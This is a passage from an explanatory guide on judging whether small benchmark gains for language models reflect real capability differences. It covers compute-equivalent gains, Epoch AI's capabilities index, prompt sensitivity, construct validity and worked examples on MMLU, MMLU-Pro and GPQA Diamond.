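| 70 billion | 83.6% | 66.4% |
| 405 billion | 87.3% | 73.3% |

The two steps in model size are unequal, so their gains are easier to compare as MMLU points per tenfold increase in parameters. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters multiplies the size by 8.75, which is 0.94 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the 14.2-point gain by 0.94 gives 15 points per tenfold increase. Going from 70 to 405 billion is 0.76 of a tenfold increase and added 3.7 points, or 4.9 per tenfold increase.

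The next table does the same for the Llama 2 models, using the HELM scores that Mai and Liang measured with one set of prompts. The last column shows the factor by which compute must grow to add three points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds *s* points, that factor is 10^(3/*s*).

| Family and benchmark | Step in parameters | Scores | Points per tenfold increase | Compute needed for three points |
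|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 7 to 13 billion | 45.8% to 55.4% | 36 | 1.2 times |
| Llama 2, MMLU | 13 to 70 billion | 55.4% to 69.5% | 19 | 1.4 times |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 8 to 70 billion | 69.4% to 83.6% | 15 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 70 to 405 billion | 83.6% to 87.3% | 4.9 | 4.1 times |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Pro | 8 to 70 billion | 48.3% to 66.4% | 19 | 1.4 times |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Pro | 70 to 405 billion | 66.4% to 73.3% | 9.1 | 2.1 times |

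A prompt that adds three points to a model scoring 50% gives the same gain as a slightly larger training run. For a model scoring 85%, gaining three points by scaling would take about four times the compute.

The gains flatten partly because fewer wrong answers remain at the top. Log-odds adjust for this, but the slope still falls. Between the two smaller Llama 3.1 models, it is 0.86 per tenfold increase in parameters on MMLU and 0.80 on MMLU-Pro. Between the two larger ones, it is 0.39 and 0.43. Faulty questions may account for some of the remaining flattening on MMLU. Instruction tuning also contributed, because it happened to help the middle model most. Before it, the models scored 66.7%, 79.3% and 85.2% on MMLU, which gives slopes of 13 and 8 points instead of 15 and 5.

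Parameter count is a poor guide to scores across model families. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 69.4% in Meta's test, and Llama 2 with 70 billion, released a year earlier, scored 69.5% on HELM. The newer model is about a ninth of the size, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Multiplying billions of parameters by trillions of tokens gives 120 for Llama 3.1 and 140 for Llama 2, so training them took about the same compute. The scores match so closely partly by luck, since the prompts differed, but training compute predicts these scores better than size does.

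### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this kind of conversion into a general measure. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as prompts, tools and extra fine-tuning, even when researchers had tested them on different benchmarks. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as the technique. They define it in four steps:

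1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique. *C* should be the least compute that can reach *p*.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute *C*, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 83.6% on MMLU (*p*) when it answered directly after five examples, and 86.0% (*p*\*) when it used written reasoning with no examples. The 405-billion version scored 87.3% with direct answers, so 86.0% is 65% of the way from the smaller model's score to the larger one's. The larger model took 5.8 times the training compute, and 65% of that increase on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 5.8^0.65, or about 3.1. Written reasoning therefore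 raised this model's score on this benchmark about as much as tripling its training compute would.

The estimate is rough because it assumes a straight line between two models. Meta also trained the smaller versions on more tokens than would be most efficient for their size, so training 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than is needed to reach 83.6%. Written reasoning raised the largest version's score from 87.3% to 88.6%, but there is no larger Llama 3.1 to show how much more compute would have given the same gain.

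#### Lower bounds

Davidson and colleagues had the same difficulty with most of the techniques they reviewed. They relied entirely on published results, which rarely include a model of exactly the right size. Often the best evidence they could find was a small model with the technique beating a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train. The gain is therefore equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute, but this comparison isn't enough to tell whether it is 21 times or 200.

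Davidson and colleagues estimate that adding worked examples to the prompt improved results on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. The gain was smaller on other benchmarks. Chain-of-thought was equivalent to a more than 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. Neither method needs further training, but the researchers estimate that chain-of-thought costs about ten times as much to run as a direct answer, and worked examples between 5 and 50 times as much.

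#### One task at a time

A compute-equivalent gain of 9 on a benchmark does not make a model equal to one trained with nine times the compute, because extra training compute tends to improve performance on most tasks, whereas a prompt or a tool often helps on only a few. The largest gain in the review came from training a model on human examples and preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This was worth more than 3,900 times the compute at following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks, but it brought no gain on many others. Another technique, which combined carefully cleaned training data with a majority vote over many answers, was worth more than 2,000 times the compute on two mathematics benchmarks and more than 6 times on two in science and engineering.

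The measure also depends on the model family. If a family gains little from more compute, any prompting gain will look valuable, because *C*′ then has to be very large. On MMLU, the same three-point prompting gain would match the effect of using four times the compute between the two largest Llama 3.1 models, and 1.6 times between the two smallest.

#### Values from another period

The published figures describe models from before 2024, at the sizes that the original papers used. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought usually helps larger models more, but they do not estimate how their values would change with scale. In their comparisons, the model without the technique did not reason in writing, whereas reasoning models now do so by default. In the tests by Aali and colleagues, o3-mini lost 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro, which would put the compute-equivalent gain of a request to reason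 at or slightly below 1. The values of 26 and 9 are therefore evidence of what prompting did for older models, but weak evidence of what a new prompt will do for a model of late 2026.

### GPT-4's better prompt and the step from GPT-3.5

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gives MMLU scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for its successor, GPT-4, both with plain prompts, a gain of 16.4 percentage points. An extended version of Microsoft's prompting method, Medprompt, then raised GPT-4's score by another 3.7 points, to 90.1%.

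| Measure | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 with Medprompt | Prompt's gain as a share of the generation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16.4 | 3.7 | 23% |
| Errors removed | 55% | 27% | 40% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.00 | 0.36 | 36% |

The 40% in the second row is lower than 27 divided by 55 because successive error reductions do not simply add up. Removing 27% of the errors and then 27% of those that remain leaves 53% of the original errors, so it takes about two and a half such steps to remove 55%, as GPT-4 did.

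The gain from the prompt was thus between a fifth and two fifths of the gain from a new model generation on this test. That is a lot for a method that needed no training, though it took up to 31 model calls per question. It equals the 3.7 points that Llama 3.1 gained from growing to 5.8 times its size, and the prompted model started from a higher score.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the 84.2% that Google measured for GPT-4, the prompt added 5.9 points and the new generation added 14.2, so the prompt's gain rises from 23% to 42% of the generation's gain. GPT-3.5 might also have gained from Medprompt, which would change the difference between the two generations when each uses its best prompt.

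### Epoch AI's capabilities index

MMLU can't show how fast the best models have improved since GPT-4 because their scores are too close to its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one scale with no maximum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A ten-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

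The index rests on a statistical model similar to the one behind PromptEval. Each language model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same improvement takes 13 index points. The same gain in accuracy can therefore reflect a much larger rise in the index on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI. Between index scores of 145 and 150, the expected score rises by 10 percentage points on WeirdML and by 24 on ARC-AGI.

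#### From MMLU points to index points

In the formula, log-odds rise linearly with capability, by *α* per index point. Models that have both an MMLU score and an index score give an estimate of *α* for MMLU. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 at 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the log-odds of the MMLU score rose by 1.11 over 13.6 index points, or 0.08 per point. The figure for MMLU-Pro is the same to two decimals. The step from GPT-3.5 (113.0 for the June 2023 version) to GPT-4 (126.2) also gives about 0.08.

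These agree more closely than the data justify. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 runs from 104 to 121, and some of the MMLU results may have been used to calculate the index scores. The slope of 0.08 is good enough for a rough conversion between MMLU points and index points if the MMLU score is well below the ceiling.

The relationship fails near the top. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Gemini 3.8 Flash an index score of 157, 31 points above GPT-4. With a slope of 0.08, its predicted MMLU score is 98.7%, but Li and colleagues measured 94.4%. Because some questions are faulty, even a perfect model would probably score only 95% to 97%, so a model could not reach the predicted score without memorising the answer key.

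#### The yearly pace

Epoch AI fits separate trend lines to the record-setting models without reasoning and to the record-setting reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 index points per year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, improved by 14 points per year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which went back to December 2021, found gains of about 8 points per year before April 2024 and 15 after it. Although they divide the models differently, both analyses show that progress has roughly doubled in speed.

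Thirteen reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, raising the top score from 136.6 to 162.5. A new record came about every seven and a half weeks and added 2.15 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-5 Pro over GPT-5 to 6.0 for o1 over o1-mini.

From these figures and the slope of 0.08, we can work out how many points a newer model usually adds on a test like MMLU or MMLU-Pro, and how long the leading models would take to add three points.

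| Starting score | Added by an average new record (2.15 index points) | Added by a year of progress (14 index points) | Time to add three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 points | 22 points | 1.4 months |
| 80% | 2.6 points | 12.5 points | 2.1 months |
| 90% | 1.4 points | 6.5 points | 4.2 months |

MMLU's ceiling makes the real gains in the 90% row smaller than listed and the times longer. At the older pace of 6 points per year, every duration would be 2.3 times as long, and gaining three points from 90% would take nearly ten months.

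GPT-4 provides a test of the conversion. Medprompt's gain of 0.36 in log-odds corresponds to 4.5 index points, or about nine months at the pace of that period. No model passed GPT-4's index score by that much until o1-mini in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 had been about three points above the fitted line, so its successors first had to catch up. A figure in months reflects the average pace and can easily be wrong by a factor of two in a single case.

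#### Size and recipe

Epoch AI combines index scores with estimates of each model's training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software.

Meta's Llama models show how much a better training recipe can add without a larger model. Meta released 70-billion-parameter versions in April, July and December 2024, all trained on about the same number of tokens. Their index scores were 122.6, 125.5 and 127.4, a rise of 4.9 points in under eight months. In July 2024, the 405-billion-parameter version scored 3.5 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter one. The intervals around these scores are 6 to 8 points wide, so the index can't establish which gain was larger, but a better recipe can plausibly add as much as greater size.

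When a paper compares a prompting gain with "scaling", it matters whether the training recipe is held fixed. A three-point gain from a prompt may match what several times the training compute would add with the same recipe, yet equal only a few months of ordinary progress, because newer models also use better recipes.

#### Error bars

Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that score ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of 6.4 points, which equals five and a half months of progress at the current pace. The previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored only 0.8 points lower.

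Separate intervals for two models overstate the uncertainty in comparing them, because some of that uncertainty affects both models alike, as in a paired comparison of two accuracies. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its method so that it can give the probability that one model is more capable than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces the new method, which estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together as probability distributions. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. In October, the rounded scores were 169 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1. So a gap of three index points can make it close to certain which model is more capable,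 and one model can have a slight lead even when the rounded scores are tied.

Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra first appeared at 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. By October it was at 169, a rise that equals two and a half months of progress. The change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

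Saturated benchmarks are also a problem here, because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100% in the formula. The calculation therefore has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one, such as 99%, and the result depends on which value is used. Tim H (2026) raises this as a weakness of the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

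### Gaps between the leading models in late 2026

The top models now score almost the same on the older multiple-choice tests. In September, the five leaders on GPQA Diamond were only three questions apart, so a new prompt that raised the fifth model's score by three percentage points would put it ahead of the first. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, reports that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is 96.0%, less than one question below the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis measured.

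MMLU-Pro scores are still rising a little. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from November 2025, scored 90.1% in Artificial Analysis's test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September 2026, scored 93.8% in the test by Li and colleagues. The gain of 3.7 points took Google nearly ten months. The two models differ by about four index points, so the slope of 0.08 predicts a gain of 2.5 points. The other 1.2 points could easily come from the different testers and prompts.

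The same models differ clearly on harder tests. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, notes that OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

The indexes include harder tests like these, so they are better for comparing the leaders. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The table converts its lead, and the gaps among the October leaders, into months at a rate of 14 points per year.

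| Models compared on Epoch AI's index | Gap | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (174) and GPT-6 Astra (169) | 5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (169) and Claude Opus 5.5 (169) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (169) and GPT-6.1 Sol (168) | 1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (169) and Gemini 4 Argon (166) | 3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (169) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (157) | 12 | 10.3 |

Fable 5.2's lead was unusual. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, projected a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend line.

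Most gaps between rival flagships are smaller, at one to three index points, or one to three months. For a model at 90% on MMLU-Pro, such a gap would be 0.7 to 2 points. Prompts typically change a reasoning model's score by between −3 and +3 points, which can be more than that gap, so a developer's choice of prompt can decide which of two current flagships scores higher on such a test.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis averages several benchmarks. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points, Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 57. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September, so OpenAI's best model gained about 2 points a month. At that pace, the one-point gap between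 Carbon and Opus 5.5 equals about two weeks of progress. One pair of releases is weak evidence of a trend, though, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents.

Points on this index aren't comparable across versions. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), an article on a French site, traced a widely repeated five-point lead for Claude Fable 5.1, 66 to 61, to an outdated version. Both models scored 53 on the version current in September, and Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported equal scores. Changing the mix of benchmarks removed a gap that would have looked like months of progress.

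The best models are also close in human preference. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Stanford HAI found the best models of the top four developers within 25 rating points of each other in March 2026, compared with about 97 a year earlier. If the ratings work as they do in chess, a model with a 25-point lead would win about 53% of votes against the lower-rated model, and one with a 97-point lead would win about 64%. In tests of professional work such as tax, finance and law, the best 15 models were sometimes only 3 percentage points apart.

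An average over many benchmarks can hide larger differences within one model. When Lee broke down GPT-6 Astra's first index score of 166, the model had 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. That six-point difference is three times Astra's overall lead over Claude Fable 5.1 and equals about five months of progress. Fable 5.1 was two points behind overall but scored 167 in software engineering, three points above Astra.

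## Decide whether the gain shows a difference in capability

A gain of a few points can be statistically significant, persist with other prompts and still be weak evidence of what a model can do, because capability covers far more than one test. For a new model, it matters whether the lead carries over to other tests and tasks. A gain from a new prompt is harder to interpret because the model's parameters haven't changed. The gain must come either from an ability the model already had or from a better fit between the prompt and the test.

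### Best-prompt scores and plain-prompt scores

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a gain from a better prompt. Some think the best prompt shows what the model could already do, so leaderboards and safety tests should report the score it produces. Others think a plain prompt shows the performance users get, and that a tuned prompt mostly measures how much effort went into tuning it.

#### The case for the best prompt

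Solving a problem without help shows that a model has the ability, but a low score with one prompt is only weak evidence that the ability is missing, because the prompt may be at fault. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, states in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance that results from a prompt that works badly on a model reveal little about what that model could do with a suitable one.

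This matters most in safety testing, because someone who wants to misuse a model will try more than one prompt. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the claim is about capability. It cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget tenfold improved results on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

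Companies that choose a model for one task have a similar reason, since they will tune the prompt for whichever model they pick. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models from 2024 on MMLU, two other public benchmarks and five industry datasets, first with one shared prompt and then with instructions optimised for each model. Optimising reversed the order of 3 of the 10 model pairs on MMLU, and an average of nearly 4 in 10 across the eight datasets.

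These reversals are hard to interpret because Sadjoli and colleagues ran the optimisation only once per model, so some of the changes may be luck. They also did not test reasoning models. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place, ahead of three closed models. Better instructions can't teach a model mathematics, so probably either the shared prompt had held some models back or the scores were so close that small changes decided the order.

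A best-prompt ranking is also easy to manipulate. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, the kind that Medprompt uses to find similar questions. When one model got its best prompt and the others got their worst or default prompts, any model in the study could rank first, even the one that had been last. Ranks still changed noticeably when the others all kept their default prompts, which is close to what happens when a developer tunes only its own model.

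Spending equal effort on optimising each model's prompt can still favour some models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor but overtook both after optimisation. The best optimisation method varied from model to model, so a tester who tries only one method may help some models more than others.

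#### The case for a plain prompt

*simple evals* uses a short, simple instruction because most people type a question without tuning anything. A plain prompt also takes little compute and is hard to tailor to one test. Microsoft, whose elaborate prompting method set a record for GPT-4, recommends measuring a model with simple prompts before adding methods that take more compute.

Even with a plain prompt, a benchmark doesn't reproduce the accuracy users get. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 MMLU questions by chatting with one of two language models, and collected 7,336 conversations. The accuracy of the model alone did not predict the accuracy of the person and model together, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

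A plain prompt isn't neutral either. In tests by Aali and colleagues, changing only the prompt's layout raised o3-mini's GPQA score by nine points.

#### Which score to report

The choice of setup should depend on the claim. OpenAI recommends the strongest realistic setup for a claim that a model can do something, and the same tasks, scoring and budget for a claim that one model beats another. If each model had its own optimised setup, the report should call the result a comparison of systems. By that rule, the 90.10% on MMLU that Microsoft published for GPT-4 is the score of a system that makes up to 31 GPT-4 calls per question.

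Reporting both scores is better still, because the difference between them shows how much depends on tuning. That difference is a fair estimate only if the tuning used separate questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that leaves 40 to 59 questions for the final score, which gives a standard error of 4 to 5 points at 90% accuracy.

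### What a benchmark score can support

Even with the right prompt, the test may not measure the ability people care about. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. On MMLU, the questions stand in for academic and professional knowledge, and picking one of four options stands in for being able to use that knowledge.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic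 setting. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers rating the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In 12.3% of the papers, the researchers took all their questions from readily available sources, much as the students who compiled MMLU took theirs from free websites. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

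They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems but want more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning. MMLU has similar limits. A three-point gain on it is good evidence that a model does better on multiple-choice exam questions, but much weaker evidence that it would give a patient or a client better advice.

### Evidence from other tests and tasks

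Scores on other benchmarks are the easiest additional evidence to collect. In the *simple evals* table, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.9% on MMLU at its default setting, only 1.1 points above o1. It led o1 by 7.1 points on GPQA and by 6.8 on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions have no answer options. The small MMLU gain reflected a broader improvement.

Models with nearly equal MMLU scores can also differ widely on other benchmarks. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU and o4-mini 90.0%, but o4-mini led by 11.3 points on GPQA and GPT-4.1 led by 21.4 points on SimpleQA.

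Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that many measurements of the same ability should give a better estimate than one, even if each benchmark has faults. This works only if the faults are unrelated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks using results from 53 models and finds that benchmarks with a shared design, such as the same score format or task structure, sometimes correlate more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A model that gains three points on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro may only have become better at choosing among options, so a gain on a test in another format is stronger evidence of a difference in capability.

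Model size is another shared cause. Kearns analysed results from Hugging Face's leaderboard and found that the main ability standard methods extract from the scores seems to be a proxy for size. A prompting gain is easier to interpret in this respect because the model's size stays fixed.

One model's lead over another should also hold with several reasonable prompts, and a new prompting method should help several models, each measured against a baseline that suits it. Testing on new questions then shows whether the gain depends on questions that the model or the tuner has already seen. According to Bean and colleagues, models scored markedly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because of contamination.

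#### Free-form answers

Removing the options tests whether a model can produce an answer, not just recognise one. To measure how much the options alone reveal, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. The wrong options that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro may have made the right ones easier to spot. Models that see the question don't necessarily use such clues.

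Chandak and colleagues then had 17 models answer questions without seeing the options. They kept only questions that have one right answer and make sense on their own, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. Another language model checked each reply against the reference answer. The best checker model agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%. Some rankings changed significantly. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rise.

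Removing the answer options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six models on 850 pairs of answers about current news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on the grader, but the models ranked the same. Six models make only 15 pairs of models that could switch order, compared with 136 for the 17 models in the study by Chandak and colleagues.

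The link is weaker on individual questions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) reports tests of five closed models on questions about long recordings. Given one question that a model got right with options and one that it got wrong, its free-form answer was better on the question it got right only 65% of the time, and 50% would mean no connection.

Answer options can help a model or mislead it. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without them on 200 questions about video. But its free-form answer was at least partly right on 37% of the questions it got wrong with options. Most of these gaps between formats are several times larger than a three-point gain, so a small lead with options may well disappear without them.

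#### Practical tasks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the relationship between academic scores and practical usefulness as largely unmapped. It distinguishes criterion validity (whether differences between models on a benchmark match differences in some outcome that matters) from incremental validity (whether the benchmark adds anything to a general measure of ability). MMLU might have criterion validity but lack incremental validity, because a model that leads on MMLU often leads on most other things too. A trial on the task itself avoids this problem, but someone has to build the trial.

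### Four worked cases

The numbers in these cases are invented but typical of real claims. The last column accounts only for sampling error, assuming one run and a paired comparison.

| Claimed gain | Scores | Extra right answers | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 20-call prompt | 88.0% to 91.0% | 422 | 0.5 points |
| MMLU, new model | 92.0% to 93.0% | 141 | 0.4 points |
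| GPQA Diamond, new version of a model | 83.8% to 87.9% | 8 | 4.8 points |
| MMLU-Pro, chain-of-thought in a small model | 42.0% to 48.0% | 722 | 0.9 points |

#### Three points on MMLU from a 20-call prompt

A research group reports a gain from changing how it prompts the same model. The baseline prompt gives five worked examples and asks for a direct answer. The new method uses better-matched examples, asks for written reasoning, and takes a vote over 20 answers. GPT-4 gained 3.2 points when Microsoft made a similar change, so the reported gain is believable.

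The group also tries a single call that asks the model to reason, which scores 89.4%. Reasoning alone therefore accounts for 1.4 of the 3 points, and the examples and the other 19 calls add 1.6. On 2,000 new questions without answer options, the 20-call prompt leads the single call by 1.2 points, which is not statistically significant.

The gain shows that the model could already answer more of these questions than its direct answers suggested, but not that it is more capable than another model that scores 90% with one call. A larger model might also score higher for the price of the 20 calls.

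#### One point on MMLU from a new model

A developer tests its new model and the previous one with the same short prompt, and the new model scores one point higher. That lead is more than twice the smallest significant difference, but this threshold doesn't account for how scores vary between prompts. If each model's score varies across reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as it did for the steadier models in Nvidia's tests on MMLU-Pro, the smallest significant difference rises to 1.2 points, which is more than the lead.

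The one-point gain counts for more than it seems to because the old model was already near the highest achievable score. A perfect model would lose 2.7 to 4.8 points to faulty questions, so the old model had only 3.2 to 5.3 points left to gain. If the gain is real, the new model closed between a fifth and a third of that gap.

MMLU can't show whether the new model is more capable in this case. If the new model also leads by 6 points on 1,500 free-form science questions and by a similar margin on practical coding tasks, it is more capable, as o3 was compared with o1, and the MMLU score adds little evidence. If it leads on neither, a buyer should treat the two models as equal.

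#### Four points on GPQA Diamond

A company runs the old and new versions of its model once each, and they get 166 and 174 of the 198 questions right. The new version gets 15 questions right that the old one misses, and the old one gets 7 right that the new one misses. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 13% of the time.

The company then runs each version 16 times. The averages are 85.3% and 86.9%, so the lead shrinks to 1.6 points. If prediction noise is about twice as large as data noise, the smallest significant difference is now 2.4 points, so this lead is not significant. On 1,500 new science questions without answer options, the new version scores 61.0% and the old one 60.2%, a difference that is also too small to be significant.

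The company has shown neither a difference in capability nor that the versions are equal, since a true lead of up to 4 points would be consistent with the 16 runs. It could check which subjects the extra correct answers came from. NIST found that GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models it tested. If most of the extra correct answers are in chemistry, a few hundred more chemistry questions would be a better next test than more runs of the same 198 questions.

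#### Six points on MMLU-Pro from chain-of-thought in a small model

A model with 4 billion parameters scores 42.0% when asked for only a letter and 48.0% when asked to reason first. Sampling error can't explain the gain, and both scores are far below the maximum, so the main risk is a weak baseline. The scoring program finds no letter in 4% of the letter-only replies and 1% of the reasoned ones, and it replaces each missing answer with a random guess. If the model would have got about 45% of those questions right and a guess gets about 10%, the extra unreadable replies lower the baseline by 0.03 × 35, or about one point, and reasoning accounts for the other five.

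Such a gain can transfer across benchmarks in a real model. Aali and colleagues found that adding chain-of-thought to the same prompt layout raised Qwen3 4B's score by 24.5 points on MMLU-Pro, 14.8 on GPQA, 4.6 on GSM8K and 9.9 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions and has no answer options.

If the small model in this case also gains on tests like these, its six points show a real ability to solve problems when it can write out its reasoning, but not that it knows more or matches a larger model. Chain-of-thought cut Qwen3 4B's deficit to Llama 3.3 70B from 19.8 to 2.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 8.7 to 5.0 points on HeadQA, where many questions test medical recall.

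### An order of checks

These checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A gain that fails an early check rarely justifies the cost of the later ones.

1. Write down the claim. Decide whether it concerns a model, a prompt, or a whole system with its calls and tools.
2. Compare the setups, and rerun the baseline if they differ.
3. Convert the points into questions, and compare the gain with the smallest significant difference for that test.
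4. Find out how many prompts, models and tests the researchers tried, and whether they chose the winner on the questions they report.
5. Rerun both systems with several reasonable prompts.
6. Compare the score with the benchmark's ceiling, and check how many of the new right answers are on faulty questions.
7. Compare the gain with what similar prompts or newer models usually add. Look for a weak baseline if it is much larger.
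8. Test on new questions in another format, preferably without options.
9. Try both systems on the task that matters, and compare their cost for the same result.

### Buying a model, publishing a method and judging a risk

A buyer can use public scores to make a shortlist and then go almost directly to the last check. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents good evaluation practice as a way to inform procurement, but no public benchmark includes the buyer's own documents or customers. The buyer should tune a prompt for each candidate, with equal effort, and score the candidates on tasks not used for tuning. Reliably detecting a five-point difference at 80% accuracy takes about 500 tasks. If a smaller trial finds no clear winner, the buyer can choose on price and speed, because picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal models does little harm.

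Someone who publishes a prompting method has to meet a higher standard, since others will build on the result. The paper should compare the method with the best simple prompt for each model, report the number of model calls, test several models, and publish the results for each question.

When judging risk, underestimating a model is usually a more serious error than overestimating it. A gain too small to be significant doesn't rule out a dangerous ability, and the score with the best prompt is more relevant than the score with a plain one. OpenAI advises reporting results as a lower bound if they are still improving with more effort. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protections in place before a model reaches the level that testers consider hazardous, because outsiders can cheaply improve a model after its release. Most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance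 more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

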